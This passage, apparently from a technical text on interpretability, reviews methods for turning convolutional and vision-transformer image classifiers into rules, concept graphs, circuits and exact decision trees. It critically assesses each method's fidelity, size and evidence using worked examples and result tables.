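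The procedure can continue down through the network, with further trees predicting the state of each filter in the 13th layer from the filters in the 12th, and so on. To classify a new image, ERIC measures only the lowest of these layers and uses the rules to derive the rest, so mistakes can build up. If a rule has five conditions and the rules below get each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all five are right only 77% of the time.

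Townsend and colleagues chained up to six layers of VGG-16, from the 13th down to the eighth. As they added layers, the program covered more of the network but became less accurate, and its size grew exponentially even though they had made the trees stop branching sooner.

### Results on road scenes

The researchers took five kinds of road scene from the Places365 dataset and trained a separate VGG-16 from scratch on each of the ten possible sets of three. Rules from the last convolutional layer, with trees of depth five, had the best validation accuracy. The next table gives test results for four of the ten sets.

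| Scenes | CNN accuracy | Program accuracy | Rules | Filters in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 48 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 33 |
| Desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 | 50 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 47 |

The program was on average 9.5 points less accurate than the CNN across all ten sets. Individual rules are short enough to read. The 31 rules for desert road, driveway and forest road contain 171 conditions, an average of about 5.5 per rule.

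The error rates limit how often the program and the CNN can disagree, as they did for the soft tree. The two disagree on at most 37.1% of images in the top row and at least 21.3% in the bottom row.

Townsend and colleagues argue that the rules faithfully represent how the CNN reaches its answers. They show three photographs that the CNN and the program misclassified in the same way. In one, both classified a forest road with few trees and some grass beside it as a desert road. The rule suggests a believable cause for this mistake, which is useful, but three chosen photographs are weak evidence that the rules are faithful.

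The tree also does not use the weights of the CNN's fully connected layers. It might therefore include a filter that tends to be active when the CNN outputs "street" but does not influence that output, much as a mouth filter might have predicted the lipstick score. The researchers could have tested this by deleting the crowd filter's activations, as in the experiment on birds, but they did not.

### Defaults and exceptions

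*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) kept ERIC's outline but changed the threshold and the rule learner. It calculates each norm as the square root of the sum of squares, and sets a filter's threshold at 0.6 times the mean of its norms plus 0.7 times their standard deviation. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, the threshold is 38.

The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, writes general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". A NeSyFOLD rule might be

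bathtub AND NOT bed AND NOT exception 1 → bathroom,

where separate rules define exception 1. The algorithm adds conditions to a rule so that it covers many images of the target class and few others. It tolerates some errors at this stage, up to a set ratio of wrong images to right ones. If the limit is 0.8, it can accept a rule that covers 100 bathrooms and 30 bedrooms. It then swaps the roles of the two groups and searches for conditions that pick out the 30 bedrooms, which become the exceptions.

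The finished rules form an ordered list, and the program checks a rule only if every rule above it does not apply. A short rule near the bottom therefore depends on all the earlier ones. ERIC's rules come from complete paths through a tree, so they can be read in any order. The usual measure of size, the total number of conditions across all rules, does not reflect this difference.

The next table compares the two methods. Each cell gives accuracy, fidelity and size, in that order. The last column shows results for CNNs retrained with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a small number of filters.

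| Images | CNN accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
| The same two and kitchen | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
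| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 90%, not reported, 127 | 92%, 94%, 26 | 91%, 92%, 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 75%, not reported, 176 | 79%, 83%, 60 | 78%, 82%, 23 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rule sets are clearly smaller than ERIC's, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from earlier papers. The CNN accuracies in the table are for the NeSyFOLD networks, which started from a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, while ERIC's road-scene networks started from random weights.

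Both CNNs' accuracies are known for the two sets of road scenes. On desert road, driveway and highway, ERIC's program was 8.6 points less accurate than its CNN, and NeSyFOLD's rules were 10 points less accurate than their own CNN. On the other set, ERIC lost 4.4 points and NeSyFOLD lost 4. NeSyFOLD's higher accuracy on road scenes seems to come mostly from a better CNN. Its main improvement is that its rule sets are a third to a fifth the size of ERIC's.

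### More classes, less agreement

NeSyFOLD's fidelity, the share of images on which its rules give the same answer as the CNN, falls from 93% with two classes of indoor scene to 85% with three, 67% with five and 46% with ten. The CNN also becomes less accurate as classes are added, but the rules deteriorate much faster.

The researchers achieved even that result only by learning the ten-scene rules from the 10% of images in each class on which the CNN was most confident. An earlier paper, *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023), used all 40,000 training images. With that full set, NeSyFOLD's accuracy averaged 20%, and FOLD-SE-M found no rules in two of five runs.

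Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of filters. More classes need more filters, and each filter loses information when its output is converted to a bit. The number of classes cannot fully explain the decline, however, since fidelity was higher with 43 traffic signs than with five kinds of room. The researchers suggest that filters can represent the signs more easily because the signs have well-defined edges. Even on the signs, the rules are 23 points less accurate than the CNN.

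### Fitting the filters to the rules

Elite BackProp reduces the number of filters that matter for each class. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, rank the filters by their total activation on images of a class and call the top K its elite. During training, an image of class c adds this penalty to the usual loss:

λ Σⱼ w_jc Aⱼ, where w_jc = 0 for elite filters and D_jc / D_Kc for the rest.

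Here Aⱼ is filter j's average activation on the image, D_jc is its accumulated activation on class c, and D_Kc is the accumulated activation of the lowest-ranked elite filter. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. If D_Kc is 200, a filter with an accumulated activation of 150 has a weight of 0.75, and one with 20 has a weight of 0.1. The penalty therefore suppresses activation most strongly in the filters that just miss the elite. Classes can share elite filters, so a filter that detects trees can be elite for several kinds of road.

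Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method by growing decision trees on the bits. On three road scenes, fidelity rose from 82.35% to 89.87%, and the number of filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12. The CNN also became slightly more accurate. On six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.68% to 72.69%, and the number of filters fell from 54 to 26. A simpler method, which keeps only the k strongest activations in a layer, reached 71.19% on the animals but needed 48 filters. On that dataset, most of the gain in fidelity seems to come from having fewer active filters, while ranking them by class mainly shortens the rules.

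In NeSyFOLD, Elite BackProp cut the average rule set from 120 conditions to 36 and raised average accuracy from 75% to 78%. But the rules describe a retrained network, as with the filter loss.

In their 2023 paper, Padalkar and Gupta avoid retraining by grouping similar filters. For each filter, they take the ten images that activate it most and compare its feature maps on those images with those of every other filter. Filters above a set similarity join its group. The group's norm is the average of its members' norms, and a threshold turns that average into one bit.

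Grouping reduced the rule set for bathrooms and bedrooms from 28 conditions to 11, and the one for five kinds of room from 131 to 83, while barely changing accuracy. Each condition now depends on a group that may contain several filters, so the smaller rule sets are slightly more complex than they look.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute the loss of accuracy to binarising filters that training never prepared for it. They therefore push the filters towards 0 or 1 during training. They choose K filters for each class, either the most active ones or K at random. A filter's target is 1 for images of its class or classes and 0 for all other images. The loss compares the target with

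σ(norm − threshold),

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in the soft tree. They report average accuracy 9% higher than that of NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, rule sets 53% smaller, and a gap of only 3% to the CNN.

These gains may make the rules less informative. A filter's target depends only on the image's class, so a filter that met it perfectly would be on for every bathroom and off for every other room. The rule "filter 12 → bathroom" would then be accurate, but it would only repeat the training target. The rules were supposed to give reasons such as "this room has a bathtub", but the loss would penalise a filter that detected bathtubs for staying off in a bathroom with only a shower.

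### Where the words come from

A rule over filters at first identifies them only by number, as in "54 and not 3". Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's filters by looking at the ten training images that activated each one most strongly. Some were easy to name, such as those for crowds or walls. One filter's images had little in common except something in the centre, which was sometimes a car, once a lake and once some planks of wood. They called this filter "TreesMisc", and a rule that includes it explains very little.

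NeSyFOLD finds names automatically, using photographs in which annotators have marked the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, it takes the ten photographs with the highest norms and uses the feature maps to select the regions where the filter responds. It then scores each object:

score = selected pixels that belong to the object / all selected pixels.

The method adds the scores over the ten photographs and rescales them. The label contains the object with the highest score and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1 door1". The numbers in the label distinguish filters that share a name.

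Padalkar and colleagues call the score "intersection over union", but true intersection over union divides the overlap by the total area that the region and the object cover together. This difference can change the label. Suppose a filter selects 100 pixels, of which 40 are the whole of a lamp and 60 are part of a wall that covers 2,000 pixels. NeSyFOLD scores the wall 0.6 and the lamp 0.4, so it ranks the wall first. True intersection over union is 0.4 for the lamp and 0.03 for the wall. NeSyFOLD's formula therefore favours large background objects.

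The researchers checked the labels by hand on correctly classified test images, counting a label as right if at least one of its objects was visible where the filter responded. Wider margins did better, which is unsurprising because a label with more objects has more chances to be right.

The check covered only conditions that required a filter to be on, not negative ones. "Not bed" means that the norm of the filter labelled "bed" was below its threshold, but the room may still contain a bed. A label based on ten strong responses cannot show how the filter behaves near its threshold, where it switches between on and off.

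Padalkar and colleagues propose, as future work, an application that would test the labels much more rigorously. If a network already had filters for sand and water, a person could write the rule "sand and water → beach" and classify beaches without further training.

### Explaining, correcting and verifying a network

Even perfect labels would leave most of the CNN unexplained, because NeSyFOLD's rules replace only the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers still compute the filters' responses. If a "bathtub" filter actually responded to white tiles, as the cow network responded to grass, the rule could be just as accurate but its wording would be wrong. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution that such rules often approximate a model's decision boundary instead of describing the computation behind it.

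The rules depend even more on new training when the network is a vision transformer, which has no filters to switch on and off. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, add a layer whose units learn to be on or off for visual concepts. According to Sawant and Krejčí, the training encourages units to be mostly off, stay close to 0 or 1, and have similar patterns on images of the same class. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from these units. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule could work for a model choosing between a few kinds of room, but it doesn't describe what a bathroom looks like.

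Rules can also help people find and correct a network's biases. Gupta et al. (2024) introduced NeSyBiCor, a framework for correcting a trained CNN. A person writes logical constraints that specify the concepts the CNN is biased towards, and the framework uses them to correct the CNN. Filter labels matter even more here than in an explanation, since a mislabelled filter could lead someone to correct the wrong bias.

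Checking a network's rules, for example to confirm that no image with the bed filter on can count as a bathroom, would verify only the model that uses the rules, not the original CNN. Even at 93% fidelity, the two give different answers on about one image in 14.

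## Graphs of concepts across layers

ERIC and NeSyFOLD treat each filter as a condition with its own name, even though one filter may have several meanings and one concept may involve many filters. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) instead use a graph in which each node is a pattern of activation across all the filters in a layer. Weighted edges connect these patterns from the early layers up to the class score.

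Kowal and colleagues object that the explanatory graph covers only object parts, not textures or colours, and that its edges have no meaningful weights. Those edges record where parts lie relative to each other, whereas the edges of a VCC are meant to show how much one concept contributes to another.

### Finding concepts without a preset list

A VCC describes how one network recognises one class, using 50 images of that class and layers the researcher selects. The method starts with the highest selected layer and groups positions in each image that have similar activations, which might separate a truck from its surroundings. It then divides each region using the activations of the next layer down, so the truck might split into wheels and a cab, and repeats this step down to the lowest selected layer.

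Next, it cuts out each region, sets the rest of the image to zero, and runs the result through the network up to the layer that produced the region. Averaging over positions leaves one number per filter, so a layer with 512 filters gives 512 numbers per region. The method sorts each layer's regions into 25 clusters and discards clusters with too few images. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and a person can name it by looking at its regions. Cutting out the regions stops the surroundings from influencing the clusters, but it also feeds the network shapes on a blank background, which were not in its training data.

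The method also assigns each concept a direction in activation space, which has one axis per filter. It trains a linear classifier to separate the concept's regions from random images, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In a layer with two filters, the direction (0.8, 0.6) would mean that both filters respond more strongly when the concept is present. The first filter alone corresponds to the direction (1, 0), so a graph of filters is a special case of a graph of concepts.

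### Weighting the edges

To weight an edge, the method tests whether a small step in the earlier concept's direction brings regions closer to the later concept. For a region x of the later concept, the sensitivity is

S(x) = −∇‖f(z) − q‖ · v,

where z is the region's activation in the earlier layer, f is the part of the network between the two layers, q is the centre of the later concept's cluster, and v is the earlier concept's direction. The gradient ∇ shows how the distance to q changes with each entry of z. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which a positive value would mean that the distance grows.)

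If the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so the step brings the region closer. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which S is positive. If S is positive for 40 of 50 regions, the weight is 0.8. Edges to the class use the class score instead of the distance.

These weights measure how often the effect is positive, not how large it is, so a tiny effect that is positive for every region gets a weight of 1. A weight of 0.5 is neutral, and a weight of 0.1 means that the earlier concept has a negative effect for 90% of the regions. The method repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drops edges whose weights do not differ significantly from 0.5.

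### From brown stripes to a tow truck

Kowal and colleagues built a VCC for the class "tow truck" from all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. In the first layer, one concept consists of oriented patterns and another of the colour brown. Both feed into a second-layer concept of green and brown patterns with a particular orientation. By the eighth layer there are concepts for wheels and for patches of asphalt, which combine in the ninth into "wheel on the road". In the last layer, one concept contains tow trucks and another contains background such as roads and trees, along with people and the cars being towed.

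These last two concepts strongly influence the class score. The graph therefore shows that the network relies on background, which the tree of part contributions would have attributed to parts of the object. A VCC of GoogLeNet for the class "jay" shows a similar mixture. Its last layer separates blue jays from other jays, but also has background concepts built from branches and leaves.

### Checks on the nodes and edges

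The first check compared region sizes with the layers' receptive fields. In VGG-16, the average region grew from 3.5% of the image in the first of four layers to 46.8% in the last, while regions from an earlier method that segments by colour stayed between 2.2% and 2.8%. This growth is weak evidence that region size follows receptive field size, because the method being tested makes the lower layers' regions by dividing those of higher layers. In a vision transformer, where every layer can draw on the whole image, the regions still grew from 10.0% to 54.1%.

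The researchers ran a better check by changing the network's activations. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they picked a random concept in each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of it. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts matter to the output. But random directions are an easy comparison, because a cluster centre is an average of real activations and most random directions look nothing like one. Subtracting the average of a random group of regions would have better tested whether the clusters are meaningful.

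To check the edges, the researchers averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and compared this with the total class score of the concept's regions. The two were positively correlated in both CNNs and transformers. But a concept's depth alone could produce much of this correlation. In a ResNet-50, edges to the class have an average weight of 0.92, while edges from one layer to the next average 0.41 to 0.55. The average weight along a path is therefore about 0.59 from the first of four layers and 0.92 from the last. Regions from later layers are also larger and show more of the object, which should raise their class scores. The correlation could therefore appear even if the edges between the earlier layers were meaningless. Comparing concepts within a single layer would avoid this problem.

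### How architectures differ

In VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and the transformer MViT, the number of concepts per layer peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network. It fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. These counts partly reflect the method, which starts with 25 clusters per layer and has many more regions to cluster in the lower layers.

The comparisons between networks are more informative because the same procedure produced all the graphs. In CNNs, the number of connections per concept fell steadily with depth, while in transformers it stayed about the same until the last layer. Transformers also had more varied edge weights at the end of the network. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this variation helps transformers distinguish important concepts from unimportant ones, which might explain their better accuracy, but they did not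 test this explanation.

Training also affects the edge weights. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an average weight of 0.92 on its edges to the class, compared with 0.63 for one trained with CLIP's method. Building an all-layer graph takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor, while a four-layer graph takes 15 minutes. At that rate, building all-layer graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about four years for a single network.

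### A tricycle mistaken for a rickshaw

A VCC can also help locate the source of a mistake. When a ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues built a VCC for each class, divided the photograph into regions, and matched each region to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and folding hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards.

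Kowal and colleagues say that the hood "may cause the error", which is plausible, but matching shows only that it resembles parts of rickshaws. Masking the hood and running the network again would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

### Circuits read from the weights

The existing connections between a network's filters can serve as the graph's edges. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such connections by hand in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them in the original network. A feature is a direction in activation space, though in practice it is often a single filter.

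Their clearest example is a filter that detects curves. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects it to an earlier, cruder curve filter with the same orientation. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later filter responds when the earlier one detects short curved pieces along that curve. Weights from earlier filters for the opposite orientation are negative along it. The researchers tested their understanding by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for their account, because a mistaken one would probably have produced a detector that failed.

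A larger circuit has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before a later filter combines them. In another circuit, a filter detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several filters that mostly detect dogs, so a graph that assigns one meaning to each filter would miss the car feature there.

Weights alone don't show which connections affect a particular image, because a large weight has no effect when the earlier filter is off. Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and tracing circuits by hand is slow.

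### Firing together, sensitivity and intervention

Automated methods differ in what they count as an edge. For example, a network might have a fur filter in its first layer, an ear filter in its second and a paw filter in its third. The ear filter copies the fur filter's output. The paw filter receives the fur filter's output through a skip connection and computes min(1, 2 × fur). The fur filter's response is always 0 or 1, so all three filters turn on and off together. The table shows the results of each kind of test on a photograph with fur.

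| Possible edge | Do they fire together? | Effect of a small change in the first filter | Effect of setting the first filter to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur to ear | Yes | Ear changes by the same amount | Ear falls from 1 to 0 |
| Fur to paw | Yes | None | Paw falls from 1 to 0 |
| Ear to paw | Yes | None | None |

Co-activation supports all three edges, but the one from ear to paw is false. Those two filters fire together only because both depend on fur. Measuring sensitivity with a gradient correctly rules out that edge but misses the one from fur to paw, because the paw filter is already at its maximum. Only the intervention classifies all three correctly. The edges in a VCC record sensitivity, so they can miss connections for the same reason.

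Interventions can also mislead. If the paw filter took the larger of its inputs from fur and ear, cutting either edge alone would change nothing. A method that removed harmless edges one at a time would delete whichever it tested first and keep the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and whether an edge passes the test may also depend on which replacement is used.

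### Switching off filters

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build edges by ablation. They start from one image and find the filters whose responses to it rank in the top 1% across the dataset. They then set one of these filters to zero and record how much the response of each filter in the next layer falls. Each filter's score is its share of the total fall, so falls of 6, 3 and 1 give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A filter whose response rises scores zero, so the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads could not appear in these circuits.

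An edge must also pass a co-activation test, which requires the images that most activate its two filters to overlap more than average for that layer. This test makes the circuits easier to read but can remove real connections between filters with different meanings. The procedure then repeats from each newly connected filter. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

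To test the circuits, the researchers switched off all the circuits' filters in a ResNet-50, using 100 images. The average class score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. It fell only to 15.66 when they switched off the same number of random filters, and to 16.12 when they switched off the same number from outside the circuits. The difference is large, but the circuits start from filters that respond unusually strongly to the image, and switching off a barely active filter can hardly change the score. A comparison with equally active filters outside the circuits would have been fairer.

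That experiment also tests nodes more than edges. In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues removed individual edges in the last block of the ResNet-50, starting with the highest scores. Performance fell as they removed edges and rose as they restored them. It changed slightly faster when they used an earlier automated method by Rajaram and colleagues, which multiplies activations by gradients. That method's scores were therefore at least as good at identifying the edges that mattered to the output, even though they measure sensitivity. Kwon and colleagues note that their own method, unlike the earlier one, separates the concepts into different circuits.

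They also examined a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that the network had classified as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the score for schipperke. This is better evidence about the cause of the mistake than the matching of the tricycle's hood, because they changed the network and measured the result.

### Circuits in vision transformers

VCCs and granular concept circuits carry over to vision transformers because they require only activations and a way to change them. Kwon and colleagues replaced filters with units in the feed-forward blocks, which process each image patch separately. Switching off the circuits in three transformers reduced average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while switching off random units reduced it only to 72.76%. Tracing circuits by hand, as was done for InceptionV1, is harder to transfer. Attention heads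 move information between patches, and how much each patch draws on the others is computed separately for each image, so no fixed grid of weights describes the connection.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) tests the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. These components add their outputs to a running total, so the researchers can change what one component sends to a single later component and leave the rest unchanged. For each image, they use a second version with the object painted out. If a head sends a value of 5 when a zebra is present and 1 when it is painted out, the test replaces the 5 with 1 for one receiver only. If the zebra score barely changes, the method deletes that connection and tests the next.

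On a standard vision transformer, the remaining circuits classified images of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method for estimating the same effects needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The choice between gradient sensitivity and intervention therefore mattered a good deal in this network, unlike in the ResNet-50 comparison.

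The researchers also used circuits to defend a CLIP model against misleading words written on images. Weakening the circuit for these words cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

However, the method paints out only the object. The network that recognised cows by the grass would still output "cow" with the animal painted out, so the method could delete every edge without changing the output. Żukowska and colleagues present the focus on objects as an advantage because it keeps background correlations out of the circuits, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the network relies on the background.

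Accuracy on a single class is also a poor measure of whether a circuit matches the network, because a circuit that always output "zebra" would score 100% on zebras. In *Certified Circuits*, for example, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of a class's images and keep only the components it selects consistently. For vision models these components are nodes, and the circuit includes every connection between them. They then set all the other filters to zero and test the circuit on images of its class.

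On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classified 7% of images correctly and the circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But the circuits and the network also disagreed on at least 87% of the images, so the circuits have very low fidelity here to the network they came from.

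## Surrogates that match the network exactly

A decision tree can agree with a CNN on every possible image, unlike the circuits of Anani and colleagues. The network's weights determine the tree, so it needs no training, but for an ordinary CNN it is far too large to store. The group that introduced the explanatory graph later built a graph that exactly reproduces the network's score on every masked version of a single image.

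### From two units to four formulas

If the set of ReLU units that are on (output more than zero) is fixed, a network's score is a weighted sum plus a constant. The tree of part contributions relied on this property, which also holds when the sum is over the network's original inputs. A ReLU network is therefore equivalent to a collection of linear formulas, and the states of its units determine which formula applies.

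An example network has two inputs, x and y, which are brightness values between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, x + y − 1), and its score is 2a + b.

| Is x > y? | Is x + y > 1? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2x − 2y |
| No | Yes | x + y − 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 3x − y − 1 |

The equivalent tree tests x > y at the root and x + y > 1 on both branches, and each of its four leaves holds one formula. If x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, then a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, so the network's score is 1.3. The tree sends this input to the last leaf, whose formula, 3x − y − 1, also gives 1.3.

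A unit in a second layer adds another level to the tree, but its test differs between branches. Suppose the unit computes c = max(0, a − b). Where a and b are both on, a − b equals 1 − 2y, so the test is whether y is below 0.5. Where only a is on, c is always on, and in the other two branches it is always off. Those three branches need no further test, so the tree has five leaves instead of the eight that three units could produce.

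Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give the general procedure. Each level of the tree corresponds to one unit, and each path to one combination of states, which they call an activation pattern. To get the tests for a later layer, they combine the weights of all the layers up to that point:

Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁, with D₀ = W₀.

Here Wᵢ contains the next layer's weights and biases, and Aᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Dᵢ gives the next layer's weighted sums directly in terms of the original inputs. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme because a convolution is a weighted sum with many zero weights. Max pooling adds tests that compare the values in each pooling window, and softmax can stay outside the tree as a final step. A tree can only approximate a network whose hidden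 layers use smooth S-shaped units.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this equivalence to networks with skip connections and argues that it makes the view of networks as black boxes "obsolete". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and describes the remaining challenge as finding and storing all the regions.

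### How much pruning helps

With d units there are 2^d combinations of states, so the tree can have up to 2^d leaves. That is 1,024 leaves for 10 units and about 18 billion billion for 64. A filter has a separate ReLU at every position in its feature map, so VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of combinations then has more than four million digits.

The network is compact because its units share their weights across all these combinations, and writing out the tree undoes that sharing. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

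Many of the leaves are unreachable, as in the example with three units, and removing them does not reduce accuracy. In one of Aytekin's toy networks, this reduced 16 possible leaves to five. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, split a node only if some input that reaches it would turn the next unit on and another would leave it off. They check each condition by solving a linear program, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist.

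This saving depends on the number of inputs. A unit in the first layer divides the input space along a straight line if there are two inputs, or along a flat surface if there are more. N such cuts through an n-dimensional space create at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cuts from N. The next table applies this bound to a single layer.

| Inputs | Units | Combinations of states | Most regions possible |
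|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 37 |
| 2 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 529 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 163 |
| 4 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 41,449 |
| 32 or more | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 4.3 billion |

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. Chang and colleagues present this as their main theoretical advance. But the number of inputs appears in the exponent. Their networks had two or four inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. With that many inputs, the bound gives no saving for a layer with fewer than 150,528 units, and the saving it gives for wider layers still leaves an impossibly large tree.

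Monke and colleagues prune more aggressively by building only the branches that training examples reach. They tested the speed of their algorithm, RENTT, on networks for three small tabular datasets, including one of iris flower measurements. Extrapolating from these tests, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 GB of memory, while an earlier exact algorithm would take more than 10⁴⁹ years. They acknowledge that image tasks may still be too large.

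This tree matches the network exactly only on inputs whose activation pattern occurred in training. The algorithm can add a branch for a new pattern after running the network on the input. In a network with millions of ReLUs, almost every photograph probably has a unique pattern, so the tree would have roughly one leaf for each training image. It would have the same weakness as the bottom level of the tree of part contributions.

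### Faithful and unreadable

Within the branches it contains, the exact tree is faithful to the network's computation as well as its outputs. Its tests are the conditions that switch the network's units on and off, in the order of the layers. Because its formulas come from the network's weights, a tree for the network that recognised cows by the grass would also have to use the grass rather than the cow's shape.

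Matching the network exactly doesn't make the tree readable. A node in the heart-disease tree described earlier tests whether cholesterol exceeds 200, but a node here tests whether a weighted sum of perhaps thousands of pixels exceeds zero. The path to a leaf contains up to one such test for every ReLU, and the leaf adds another weighted sum. Aytekin is right that the whole calculation is visible, but the original network's weights were visible too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that the usual proxy for transparency is simplicity, meaning few features and few interactions between them, whereas an exact tree of a CNN has many of both.

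Monke and colleagues also warn that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate how important each input is. The weights in a leaf's formula are the gradient of the score, the same kind of quantity as the linear rationale in the tree of part contributions. They call the result a ground truth and report that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP produced different results, while only their own matched expectations in cases with a known explanation. They concede that people can define importance in different ways. The formula is exact, but its weights describe the effect of small changes, so, like that rationale, they can fail to show that a feature matters when either of two features would be enough by itself.

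Exact trees are more useful for proving properties of a network by computer. Chang and colleagues studied networks that control simple simulated machines, such as an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They wanted to verify that the car would reach the top within a set number of steps from any starting position in a given range. A proof about an exactly equivalent tree also holds for the network, unlike a proof about NeSyFOLD's rules, so the network can keep controlling the car.

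They converted every controller in under 60 seconds. Verification with the trees was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for a pole-balancing task. The car has two inputs and the pole has four, so the smaller gain for the pole fits the pattern in the table. Verification was still difficult. When the researchers checked all the steps at once, verifying a car controller with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, and verifying its three-leaf tree took that long beyond 64.

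### When a network contains a small tree

A network may also have learned a function that a small tree can compute exactly. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that an algorithm can find that tree efficiently if the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple enough way. Unlike TREPAN, the algorithm can use the network's internal activations.

The theorem concerns inputs made up of d yes-or-no values. Let φ(x) be the network's internal representation of input x, for example the outputs of all its m units. For each path from the root of the tree to a node, let g(x) be 1 if x meets every condition on the path and 0 otherwise. The assumption, called the linear representation property, is that every such g has a vector of weights w, no longer than some limit τ, for which

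w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x.

For example, suppose a tree tests x₁ and then, if x₁ is on, tests x₂. The network has units for x₁ and x₂, a unit that always outputs 1, and a unit u = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 only if both inputs are on. An input takes the path "x₁ on, x₂ on" when u is 1, "x₁ on, x₂ off" when x₁ − u is 1, and "x₁ off" when 1 − x₁ is 1. Each expression is 0 on the other paths, and all three are weighted sums of the units' outputs, so the assumption holds. The assumption would fail without u, because no weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and a constant is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases.

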